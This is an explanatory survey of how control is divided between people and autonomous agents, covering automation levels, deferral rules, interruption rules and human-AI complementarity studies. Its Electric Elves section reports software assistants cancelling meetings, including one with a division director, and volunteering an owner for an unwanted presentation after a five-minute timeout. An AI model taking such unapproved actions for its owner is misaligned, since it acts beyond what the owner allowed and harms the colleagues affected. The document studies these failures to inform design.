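# Allocating control between humans and autonomous agents in mixed teams

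## What does it mean for a human or an agent to lead?

A mixed team has at least one person and at least one agent working on the same task. An agent is software or a robot that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person dictating each step. Somebody has to settle which decisions people make and which the agents make, and whether that division stays fixed or changes during the task. Psychologists began studying this problem around 1950 for air traffic control. Engineers have since faced it with undersea robots, aircraft and cars, and most recently with software assistants that move meetings and send messages for their owners.

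*Human-Agent Collectives* (Jennings, Moreau and colleagues, 2014) sets the problem in the days after a major natural disaster, when first responders, aid organisations, reporters and local people are all in the area. Several of the organisations own drones, and some residents have put up sensors, as residents did after the Fukushima accident, building and deploying over 500 Geiger counters within two weeks. At the start of the day, everyone registers what they can bring and which jobs they would like to do. Either a person or a piece of software then proposes a plan. Responders accept it, add a waypoint or two, or object that it leaves out something more important, and the agents replan until people agree.

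A group of drones then sets off to photograph one area, with instructions not to interrupt the responders until the job is complete. Partway through, one drone must manoeuvre in a tight space to photograph a building, so it asks for help. Later the drones find something that seems important enough to interrupt the responders anyway. The scenario is invented, but field trials later tested parts of it.

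It is hard to say who is leading at each of these moments because "leading" can mean having control, authority or initiative. Control is the power to make a given decision now and have it take effect. While the drones fly their search pattern, they control the route and the camera angles. Authority is the recognised right to make a decision or to overrule whoever makes it. The responders presumably keep authority throughout, since they set the task and could call the drones back. Initiative means starting something unprompted. A drone that interrupts a responder takes the initiative, but its control of the flight doesn't change.

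Responsibility, the duty to answer for the result, is different again. If a drone clips a wall while a responder steers it and its software keeps it level, who answers for the damage? Jennings and colleagues raise this question for collectives in general and leave it open. Jobs that separate responsibility from control were already spreading when the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) came out. In these jobs, the operator has overall responsibility for an automated system but usually has very little to do.

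Leading is broader than any of these. A side leads when it sets the plan or makes the decisive choices while the other side supports it. A handoff is a transfer of control from one party to another during a task, and a takeover is a handoff in which a person takes control from a running agent. When the responder steers the drone through the gap and then lets go, control moves twice, but the lead arguably stays with the drones, since the survey still follows their plan and the responder was helping with it.

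### Who is better at what

The oldest method of dividing the work does not allow for any of this movement. Fitts (1951) edited *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, the work of ten psychologists advising the American board in charge of developing air navigation. They wanted engineers to divide tasks between people and machines before building the equipment. Their advice included eleven comparisons between people and machines, which later writers named the Fitts list.

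| People seemed better at | Machines of 1951 seemed better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing very large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
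| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Taken literally, the list is a rule to automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the operator. But the 1951 group compared people with "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later. Their caution was justified, because a list drawn up today would have to move long-term storage to the machine column, and the placement of pattern perception would be at least debatable.

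Most critics of the Fitts list object to more than its out-of-date entries, which are easy to fix. de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, collected sixty years of complaints. Critics say that the list ignores fatigue, stress, learning and job satisfaction, and that it offers no guidance on tasks that humans and machines do equally well, or that neither does well. They also call it static, because a function stays wherever an engineer first assigns it. The human-factors researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods went further and rejected the whole exercise because they held that it rests on a "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can replace a person in one function while everything else stays the same. In their view, automating a task creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones.

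De Winter and Dodou nevertheless defend the list. They think it captures the main regularity of automation, that people automate what machines do better, and they point out that many of the elaborate alternatives apply to narrow cases and have been tested only in laboratories. This seems fair, but their defence treats the list as a scientific theory that explains or predicts how designers have divided tasks. They say that, from this perspective, the list does not aim to guide engineering decisions. Defended this way, it does not help a responder who has to decide at a given moment whether to take the controls.

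The 1951 report does contain one doubt about that responder. In his foreword, Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, noted the view that people are extremely poor monitors of machines, and that designers might do better to give machines most of the monitoring. He expected readers to dispute this and thought research could settle it. Many later schemes have still left a person watching a machine.

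### How much the machine does

Undersea work required a more graded approach, because deep water was dangerous for divers and the robots of the 1970s were not good enough to work there alone. The compromise was supervisory control, in which a machine acts alone for short stretches while a person watches from a distance and occasionally steps in. For this setting, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a scale of ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. The best-known summary of the scale, from 2000, is roughly as follows.

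| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
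| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

The important step is from level 5 to level 6. If the person does nothing, the action does not happen at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. A distracted responder can therefore veto the action in principle at both levels, but their inattention blocks it only at level 5. From level 7 upwards, the scale mostly measures what the person finds out afterwards rather than who decides, which is a reason to doubt any analysis that treats the ten levels as evenly spaced.

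Most tasks contain several decisions, which makes it harder to say who leads. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sought a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They separated four functions, each of which can be automated to a different level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. They accepted that automation changes what people do instead of merely replacing them, so they judged a design first by its effects on the operator, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill.

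The drone survey shows why the separation matters. The levels below are illustrative, and they apply the scale a little loosely because its wording fits decisions better than it fits photography.

| Function | What happens in the survey | Rough level |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | The drone plans its own route, takes the pictures and reports afterwards | 7 |
| Analysing | The software proposes one reading of each picture, such as "roof collapsed", and a responder accepts or rejects it | 4 |
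| Choosing | The software shortlists buildings for a closer look, and a responder picks one | 3 |
| Acting | The drone flies the close approach once a responder approves | 5 |

Somebody who insisted on a single number would average these to 4.75 and call the drone a level 5 system. Now imagine another drone with the levels 3, 5, 7 and 4. It lets a responder pick what to photograph from a short list, but it decides by itself which building deserves a closer look and tells people later. Its average is also 4.75. A rescue coordinator would care a great deal which of the two was overhead, because only one of them leaves the choice of building to a person. (Averaging ranks is bad arithmetic in any case, but people do it informally whenever they describe a whole system as "semi-autonomous".)

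The table also makes the handoff in the scenario easier to describe. When the drone reaches the tight space and asks a responder to steer, the level for acting falls from 5 to about 1, and the other three levels stay the same.

Software agents now raise the same difficulty in offices. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) still calls a ten-level scale canonical, and adds that authority may vary across the same four functions. Its example is a personal assistant with access to its owner's calendar and email. The owner may be happy for it to move a routine appointment but furious if it cancels an important meeting. Both are actions on a calendar, so even giving "acting" its own level is too coarse here, and the level has to be set for particular decisions. Mirsky and colleagues observe that users often specify the outcome they want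 far more explicitly than who may decide what on the way there.

### When both sides work on the same function

Splitting a task into four rows still assumes that a designer can set a level for each row separately. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, objected that levels of autonomy are an insufficient model for complex human-machine teams, largely because they leave out how much the members depend on one another.

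In the tight manoeuvre, the responder steers towards the window while the drone holds itself steady against the wind, so both act on the same function at the same time. In the 1970s, engineers of undersea robots called this sharing control, where person and computer work on one task together, and distinguished it from trading control, where one hands the task over completely. A level number suits trading reasonably well, but it gives the designer very little to build from when control is shared, because the manoeuvre's success depends on how the responder and the drone interact during it.

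Johnson and colleagues developed the objection into a design method in *Coactive Design* (2014). It requires observability, predictability and directability for both the human and the machine. For the responder, observability means seeing how close the rotors are to the wall and how much battery remains. Predictability means knowing whether the drone will hover, land or back out if the radio link drops. Directability means being able to stop the drone or send it another way. The drone's software, in turn, has to detect whether the responder is attending to the controls, estimate how the responder will steer, and be able to request a different approach.

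*Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022) uses two household examples to show that different kinds of dependence need different arrangements. Two people lifting a couch have to agree on a starting signal and react to it together, while two people sharing a hammer only need to notice when it is free. A drone and a responder working a joystick together are like the people lifting the couch, and two search teams taking turns with one drone are like the people sharing the hammer. A designer who thought only about levels of autonomy could easily give both pairs the same interface.

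*Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (Baber, Waterson and colleagues, 2024) rates each team member twice for every function, as a performer and as a supporter. A performer may be able to do the job alone, do it with less than full reliability, do part of it with help, or not do it at all. A supporter may be able to improve efficiency, improve reliability, provide help the performer needs, or provide no help. The paper converts these ratings into scores from 3 to 0 and applies them to four simulated agents exploring a maze.

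Their totals happen to illustrate the trouble with totals. Two of the agents each score 9 as performers. One of them gathers tokens well and is poor at helping teammates, and the other is good at helping and cannot gather tokens at all. (The scores are assumptions that Baber and colleagues assigned, so they illustrate the method and are not evidence that it works.)

The older approach is still useful, though less so than its popularity suggests. A level remains a good description of one decision at one moment. If a manufacturer states that its drone enters buildings at level 6, a buyer knows that the drone will go in unless the operator objects. Levels are also useful in experiments, because a researcher can vary the degree of automation while keeping the task the same. Endsley and Kaber did this in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), using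 a simulated control task to study intermediate levels, which other researchers had proposed as a way of keeping operators involved.

Predictions from such experiments are less reliable in practice. In a later reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often don't match what happens in real operating environments.

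Coactive design specifies what the human and the agent must each be able to see, expect and influence. But it does not by itself determine whose instruction takes priority when the responder pushes the stick forward and the software steers the drone away from the wall. The team still needs a rule about authority for such conflicts.

### Teams that nobody owns

Nearly everything above assumes that one organisation has put an operator and a machine together in a team. Jennings and colleagues dropped that assumption to study what they called human-agent collectives, open systems in which people and agents form teams, vary who leads, and disband. "Open" means that participants join and leave by choice and answer to different owners. In the disaster area, no single body employs the aid workers, the residents with Geiger counters and the reporters, so none can give orders to them all.

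The share of decisions an agent makes alone therefore has to change with the situation. This is known as adjustable autonomy, though Jennings and colleagues call it flexible autonomy. As the rescue grows to hundreds of responders, volunteers and drones, the coordinators may rely more on agents to compute plans and assign jobs. When they notice that the software is misjudging how tired people are or how hard a dig will be, they may change the plan themselves. Agents can also be in control with people in support, as in the paper's everyday examples of automatic parking and algorithmic trading.

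Researchers had been writing about dynamic allocation since at least the 1980s, out of frustration with lists like Fitts's, so varying authority was not new in 2014. Jennings and colleagues concede that none of their research areas was entirely new; their contribution was to combine them. Earlier work, as they describe it, typically assumed fixed authority relations and a largely unchanging set of skilled volunteers. In a collective, both authority and membership change. New teams form around new tasks while drones run out of power and exhausted responders go home, so a rule such as "the pilot has the final word" may fail because the pilot has left.

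Participants must also want to take part. Several days into the scenario, residents become less willing to help, and the remaining volunteers work only in their own neighbourhoods, which leaves other areas without enough attention. Adjusting the drones' autonomy will not fix this. The organisers need what Jennings and colleagues call incentive engineering, which means designing rewards, such as money or reputation, so that what participants choose to do also serves the system. The researchers also call for a record of where information came from and who or what made each decision, so that people can check it afterwards.

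Self-interest also changes the older question of who is best able to do a job. In the maze of Baber and colleagues, the team's goal is for everyone to get out by the shortest route, but an agent may prefer to collect tokens or pass through gates. Teammates may therefore have reason to distrust the member best able to do a job, and Baber and colleagues suggest that the job might then go to the next most suitable member. A Fitts list could not lead to that choice, because it compares only what people and machines can do.

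The 2014 paper is mainly a research agenda with a worked scenario, and it presents few results. Its value lies in joining three problems that different groups had studied separately. The first is who should lead on a given decision, when the most able, best-informed and most trusted members of the team may not be the same. The second is how to pass control from one member to another without harming the task during the handover. The third is why anyone with a choice would take part, or keep taking part once a machine is giving some of the instructions.

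## Which decisions does each side make better?

A list like Fitts's compares people with machines one task at a time, but when the two work together, their joint result also matters. Researchers call it complementarity when a person and an agent together do better than the better of the two alone. Suppose a doctor reads 80% of scans correctly and a program reads 90%. If the doctor reaches 85% with the program's help, the program has improved the doctor's accuracy, but the pair falls short of complementarity because the program alone would have read more scans correctly.

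In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, to see whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, the combinations beat people alone by a g of 0.64, but did worse than whichever side was better alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

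That average covers some very different results.

| Kind of experiment | Combination compared with the better side alone |
|---|---|
| People chose among fixed options | −0.27 |
| People created something open-ended, such as text or an image | +0.19 (statistically indistinguishable from zero) |
| The AI did better alone than people did | −0.54 |
| People did better alone than the AI did | +0.46 |

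Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of relative skill with a study of two tasks that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. At identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, well above what either achieved alone.

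They hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The design of the experiments probably contributed too. In over 95% of the systems, the person had the final say, so a person who was worse than the AI at the task had many chances to overrule a correct answer.

For the same reason, the average doesn't much help someone who wants to divide decisions between people and AI. Only three of the experiments assigned each side separate parts of a task in advance. Those combinations did slightly better than the better side alone (+0.22), but the experiments produced only four results in total, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

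### Results with generative AI

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using software agents to find and screen papers and extract their numbers. By 26 October 2026, the new analysis covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier one.

People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. Most researchers never tested the AI by itself, so only 171 of the 1,955 results show how the combination compares with the better of the two working alone. In those, the combination did worse by 0.35, or by 0.20 without eight outlying experiments. More capable AI has not closed this gap. A stronger AI gives better help, but it also raises the standard the combination has to beat, and a person with the final say is more likely to make the result worse by overruling it.

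Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different subtasks, whether they compared the team with people alone or with whichever of the two did better alone. This is encouraging for allocating decisions, but the evidence is weak. They tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways. They also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the software's work. They include only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so few can have used the models people were working with in late 2026.

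Some work has no single measure of which side does it better. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025) asked 486 people to think up new uses for car sensors and then refine their ideas. Some participants worked with a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that rewrote their ideas. Others had a model that only asked questions or made suggestions, so the person stayed in charge. The rest used either an unmodified chatbot or no AI. Experts from the car industry rated the ideas.

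Ideas improved whether the person or the model led. But when the model did the rewriting, the ideas became more alike and people felt less that the ideas were their own. Neither happened when participants kept the lead, and a second experiment with 640 people working on product ideas supported the findings. There was no model-only group, so the results cannot establish complementarity. They suggest that the choice of leader depends on whether a company wants one good idea or a varied set.

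### Why good advice can make an expert worse

The averages do not explain why skilled people so often fail to benefit from a good program. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) investigated this by having 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with or without a program's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the program never saw. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored everyone against the combined judgement of five experienced specialists. The program dates from 2019, so its accuracy is a poor guide to that of current medical AI, but the experiment is still informative about how experts use advice.

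The program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its predictions, the gap between their estimates and the program's shrank by 18%, so they were paying attention to it. But their accuracy did not improve on average, and they took about 4% longer. Clinical history did improve their accuracy, so they had useful information to add.

The predictions had no effect on average because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. They improved radiologists' performance when the program gave a condition a probability near zero and worsened it when the probability was intermediate. They also helped radiologists who were uncertain, but worsened the performance of those who were already confident that nothing was wrong.

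Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner and found two errors. One was that radiologists gave the program's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading. This error alone would only waste some of the benefit, because adjusting an estimate too little in the right direction still brings it closer to the truth.

The radiologists' more damaging error was to treat the program's prediction as independent of their own reading, when both came from the same X-ray. Suppose disease and health are equally likely beforehand, and a faint shadow leads both the radiologist and the program to put the odds of disease at 3 to 1. Two independent readings would justify combined odds of 9 to 1, but if both rest entirely on the shadow, the odds are still 3 to 1.

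This mistake can even shift a radiologist's judgment in the wrong direction. A prediction of 30% may be high for a rare condition, so a radiologist who treats it as fresh evidence becomes more worried. But if the radiologist has already noticed something suspicious, 30% may be lower than the program usually gives for such an image, so it should be reassuring.

The researchers then calculated who should read each X-ray, given how radiologists actually behave. For one common finding, they valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and varied the cost of missing the condition. If a miss costs less than about $100, the program should decide almost every case. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the program's prediction. The most accurate division of cases produced fewer errors than sending every case to an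 unassisted radiologist, and it saved $4.90 of radiologist time per patient.

No hospital used this system, and the researchers say it is an open question whether the conclusion applies to generative AI. Still, the conclusion is consistent with the finding that dividing work tends to be associated with better results.

### Passing on single cases

Deferral is an agent's passing of a single case to a person instead of deciding it. Madras and colleagues proposed training agents to defer in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), with the aim of improving fairness as well as accuracy. The rule behind this work fits on one line, where *x* is the case and *c* is the cost of asking:

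defer *x* if (person's expected loss on *x*) + *c* < (agent's expected loss on *x*)

Expected loss is the chance of each error multiplied by how bad that error would be. If all errors are equally bad, the agent should defer when the person's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than the cost, *c*, which has to be in the same units as the errors. In the radiology calculation, if a missed condition costs $1,000, then $10 of a radiologist's time is worth one hundredth of a miss, so sending the case to a radiologist is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected loss by more than that.

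One shortcut is for the agent to defer whenever it is unsure. An agent might, for example, be right on 97.5% of easy cases, which make up 80% of its work, and on 60% of hard ones.

| Who decides | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decides everything | 97.5% | 60% | 90% |
| People who are right on 80% of hard cases decide those | 97.5% | 80% | 94% |
| People who are right on 55% of hard cases decide those | 97.5% | 55% | 89% |

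The agent is equally unsure whichever group of people it works with, so it cannot use its uncertainty to judge whether deferring will help. The team gains only if the people are right on more than 60% of the hard cases. Even with the better group, the team asks 20 questions in every 100 cases to get four more right answers, so asking is worthwhile only if the burden of a question is less than a fifth of the value of a right answer.

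The shortcut can also get the division backwards. Suppose the people are right on only 55% of the hard cases but 99% of the easy ones. The team would then be most accurate, at 91.2%, if the agent kept the cases it finds hard and passed on the ones it finds easy, which is the opposite of what its confidence suggests. Few teams would do this, because it takes 80 questions to gain about one right answer.

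*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) contains a more general result about confidence. Suppose every team member states accurate probabilities, so that events they give an 80% chance happen 80% of the time, and the team uses a fixed rule to turn those probabilities into a yes-or-no answer. Unless the rule in effect always follows the same member, the team will do worse than its least accurate member in some situations. Even a member's near-certainty is not enough reason to let that member decide. The theorem does allow a member to step in only to correct obvious errors. To do better than that, a team needs to know more about how its members' judgements relate to one another, for instance from cases that all of them have decided.

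*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives a method for training a system to decide which cases to send to an expert. The training data consist of cases, their correct answers and the expert's decisions. The system learns a classifier, which proposes an answer, and a rejector, which either accepts that answer or sends the case to the expert. Training the two together makes sense because the classifier does not need to be good at cases that the expert will decide.

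Minimising the team's total errors directly is mathematically awkward because a small adjustment to the system usually changes no answers, then suddenly flips one. Mozannar and Sontag therefore used a smoother penalty that, in effect, treats "defer" as one more possible answer. On each training case, the penalty falls as the system puts more weight on the correct answer. If the expert was right, it also falls as the system puts more weight on "defer". They proved that this penalty is consistent, meaning that with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising it leads to the best division of cases. When consulting the expert adds no penalty of its own, the resulting system defers exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the system's own best answer.

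### What the rule needs and often lacks

The method depends on knowing how good a particular person is at a particular kind of case, and that information is much easier to collect about agents. In *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, Gu (2026) used data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models and pick the better one. Gu sorted the requests into 30 types and calculated how often each model won on each type. The proposed system guesses the type of a new request, lets the user correct the guess, and sends the request to the model with the best record on that type. If people often declared ties on that type, which Gu treats as a sign of ambiguity, the system adds safeguards such as asking a clarifying question or having a second model check the work.

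Knowing the type of request improved predictions of which model would win. But Gu did not test whether the system helps anyone work better, and the system has no equivalent record of the user's performance. An employer could build one only by scoring each employee on many cases of each type, and hard cases often have no verified answer to score against.

A group's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well any one member will decide. About a fifth of the radiologists were more accurate than the program, so the value of sending a case to a radiologist depends on who is on duty. A later analysis that Agarwal and colleagues cite found that neither experience nor unassisted accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists would benefit from seeing the program's prediction.

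Researchers are working on some of these gaps. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method for training when some expert decisions are missing and for controlling each expert's workload. It also cites work on experts who vary.

Even a good record describes how people decided before the agent began choosing their cases. A radiologist who used to see many healthy lungs may now see only images that a program was uncertain about. They may get tired, or assume that anything the program sends must be serious. Agarwal and colleagues warn that assigning cases this way may change how difficult people expect cases to be, or lead them to respond strategically. Their calculation leaves out both possibilities.

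The effect need not be enormous to matter. In the earlier example, if people's accuracy on hard cases fell from 80% to 58% once they received nothing else, the team would get 89.6% right and would do better without them. A team can find this out only by continuing to score people after deferral begins. (The rule also says nothing about how long the agent should wait for an answer.)

Another approach is to learn directly from how the team performs. In *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024) used rewards and penalties to train a manager program to choose whether a human or an automated driver controls a car. The manager makes a choice only when the car breaks a constraint, such as a minimum distance from other vehicles, and it may keep the same driver.

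When one driver was much better, the manager learned to rely on that driver. When the two were closer in ability and conditions affected them differently, some teams scored up to about 187% of the best single driver's score. This is an example of complementarity, but the whole team was simulated, so it is not evidence of how real drivers would cope with the switching.

### Who should lead in each phase

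Few teams have enough data to estimate anyone's skill case by case. They can more easily see what phase the work is in, and some researchers have proposed using the phase to decide who leads. In *Adapt and Overcome*, 103 people responded to ten short scenarios about how much autonomy an AI teammate should have during incident response. After interviewing 22 of them, the researchers concluded that a team could set the agent's autonomy separately for each part of its work cycle, according to how formal the procedures are and how predictable the tasks are. Presumably this means giving the agent more freedom while the team follows a known procedure and less while it improvises. The study measured perceptions and did not test whether teams organised this way handle incidents better.

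In *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) drew 14 principles from a review of 106 papers published since 2019. One is that people and agents should negotiate control as the phase of the work and the risk change, and that people should always be able to override the agent. For example, they cite work by You and colleagues that supports having agents lead when a team introduces its goals and people lead when it revises the work. This partly conflicts with the idea of leaving only routine work to agents, since setting goals is often the least routine part of a project.

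Much of the research in the review predates agents built on language models. Zhu and colleagues reply that their principles reflect the relationship between people and agents and do not depend on the technology. This seems plausible for the ability to override an agent, but less convincing for who should lead a particular phase, which depends partly on what the agent can do.

Predictability is a rough guide to relative skill, but it can mislead in the same way as an agent's uncertainty. If the drones in the disaster area come across something that nobody planned for, handing the lead to the responders makes sense only if they can handle it better than the software can, and sometimes it will be equally new to them.

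### Keeping a decision human anyway

Many decisions have no right answer, or people disagree about how bad each error would be. The comparison so far doesn't cover these decisions. Suppose rescuers have to choose between a school where a few children may be trapped and an office where more adults may be. An agent might estimate the number of survivors more accurately than anyone there, but its estimate doesn't settle whom the team should try to save first.

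Legitimacy is a related reason. People may accept a hard decision from an official who has the right to make it and can explain it, but reject the same decision from software. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment by Verhagen and colleagues in which giving an agent more autonomy in morally significant decisions reduced people's trust, sense of control and agreement with the decision. This is evidence about acceptance, which is not quite the same as legitimacy.

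People who stop making a kind of decision may lose the ability to make it or to notice when the agent is wrong, which leaves the agent with nobody competent to defer to. Zhu and colleagues cite work arguing that maximising an agent's autonomy can undermine human competence and the team's viability. The size of this effect is unclear because the studies in *AutoAnalysis* do not establish what happens to people's skills over time.

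Vaccaro and colleagues add that a person may be worth including if they prevent rare but very harmful errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average. This is a good reason to measure losses properly. If the agent's expected loss includes the full harm of those errors, the deferral rule will already send the relevant cases to a person. They also note that law, ethics or safety sometimes rules out full automation. In those cases, the sensible comparison is with people alone, and the human-AI combinations in both of their analyses did well by that standard.

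A counterargument is that leaving a decision to a person can lead to deaths or extra expense. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, giving people the final say led to 31 errors per 100 reviews, compared with 27 for the AI alone. The same difference in diagnosis would mean four more wrong answers per 100 patients. A hospital that required a radiologist for every X-ray would also pay about $10 per patient, even when the program would have done better alone.

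The reply is convincing for reading an X-ray, since patients presumably care more about getting the correct answer than about getting it from a human. It is much less convincing for the choice between the school and the office, where greater accuracy would not resolve the disagreement.

Even with X-rays, somebody has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable for each condition caught. The radiologists' choices implied that a false alarm was about half as bad as a miss. Doctors and patients could keep control of this value judgement while a program reads the images. A hospital worried about its radiologists losing skill could also reserve some ordinary cases for them and accept any extra errors as part of training.

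## When should an agent ask a person, and when should it stop waiting?

The deferral rule compares a person's judgement with an agent's as though both could answer immediately, but the person is often in a meeting or asleep. Before asking for a decision, an agent therefore has to consider how disruptive the interruption would be and plan what to do if the person doesn't reply.

### Act, ask or do nothing

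Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked out a rule for interruptions. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that examined each email as its user opened it and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. LookOut could then do nothing, ask the user, or go ahead and fill in an appointment. The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the help, then

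value of acting = *p* × (value of a wanted action) + (1 − *p*) × (value of an unwanted action)

The values of asking and of doing nothing have the same form.

Suppose filling in an appointment is worth 1 if the user wants it and 0 if they don't, while doing nothing is worth 0 if they want it and 1 if they don't. Asking is worth 0.8 either way, because it leads to the right result but takes some of the user's attention. LookOut should then act if *p* is above 80%, leave the user alone if it is below 20%, and ask in between. If the user is concentrating on something else and a question is worth only 0.6, LookOut should ask only when *p* is between 40% and 60%. If a question is worth less than 0.5, it should never ask.

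LookOut came with default values, but users could replace them or set the two cut-off probabilities directly. Horvitz also expected the values to change with circumstances. When a user is in a hurry, for example, failing to provide help they want does more harm, so the cut-off for acting should be lower.

The option of doing nothing is easy to neglect. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) compared people with language models as they watched a student work through brain teasers and chose whether to step in. People intervened in 74% of cases, typically about three-quarters of the way through. The models intervened in 94%, typically about a quarter of the way through, and gave away more of the solution. Under different monitoring conditions, the models' rate fell by 23 percentage points while people's behaviour hardly changed, so the models' rate is at least partly adjustable. However, a student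 working on a puzzle is a special case, because struggling with it is part of the point.

If the user didn't answer, LookOut's animated assistant waited, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. How long it waited depended on the probability that the user wanted help, and it stayed longer if it heard the user say something like "hmmm". Giving up was safe because the email was still on the screen and nobody else was waiting for the answer.

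### Why a five-minute limit failed

When an office agent waits for a person's answer, other people are usually waiting too. Electric Elves was a team of software assistants at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, where ten researchers used it heavily from June to December 2000. Each researcher had an assistant called Friday, which could move meetings, order lunch, and volunteer its owner to give a presentation. Friday contacted its owner through a workstation or handheld device, and could sometimes locate them by GPS. The hardest judgement it regularly made was whether its owner would get to a meeting on time.

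*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the first version of Friday, which went wrong. Whenever a decision came up, Friday recorded about a dozen facts, asked its owner what to do, and asked whether it should handle such decisions alone in future. It used the answers to learn one set of rules for choosing an action and another for choosing who should decide.

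If the rules gave a decision to the owner, Friday waited indefinitely for a reply. Colleagues were left waiting in the meeting room because Friday neither postponed the meeting nor told them that the owner wasn't coming. The researchers then changed Friday to decide alone if the owner didn't reply within five minutes.

This helped at first, but the failures became dramatic once the system ran around the clock. One Friday agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give, and it also cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had learned too broad a rule from its training examples. Another agent postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule didn't account for how much the delays annoyed everyone else.

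These failures had different causes. The meeting with the director was lost because Friday judged poorly and did not consider the harm a wrong cancellation would do, so a better time limit would not have helped. The 50 postponements happened because Friday chose one step at a time without looking ahead, when a single long delay would have had the same effect.

The five-minute limit was the problem because reply times varied so much. Owners took an average of five minutes to reply at their workstations, an hour on a handheld device, and about two days when the question was whether to give a presentation. If the chance of a reply in the next minute stays the same however long the agent has waited (an exponential distribution), five minutes is long enough to catch 63% of workstation replies, 8% of handheld replies and 0.2% of replies about presentations. When the five minutes ended without a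 reply, Friday was no better at making the decision than before it asked.

### Putting a price on waiting

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a transfer-of-control strategy, which is a planned sequence of handoffs with time limits. "Ask the owner for five minutes, then decide alone" is a short one. A longer strategy might ask the owner, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if there is no reply, ask again, and only then decide. To compare strategies, an agent needs four kinds of information:

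- how good each party's decision would be, counting both the chance of a mistake and the harm it would do
- the chance that the person will have replied by any given time
- the wait cost, which is what the team loses while the decision is still unmade
- the price of buying time, for instance by postponing a meeting, and how much waiting this saves

A reply is worth the quality of the decision minus the wait cost up to that point. For a strategy of asking until time *T* and then acting, the agent averages over everything that might happen:

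value = (chance of a reply before *T*) × (person's quality − average wait cost at the time of those replies) + (chance of no reply by *T*) × (agent's quality − wait cost at *T*)

Suppose the owner's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 6. Waiting carries no penalty for the first 10 minutes because the meeting hasn't started. After that, the penalty is 2 a minute because colleagues are sitting in the room.

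| Strategy | Replies take 5 minutes on average | Replies take 60 minutes on average |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone at once | 6 | 6 |
| Ask, and wait however long it takes | 8.65 | −91.6 |
| Ask for 10 minutes, then act | 9.46 | 6.61 |

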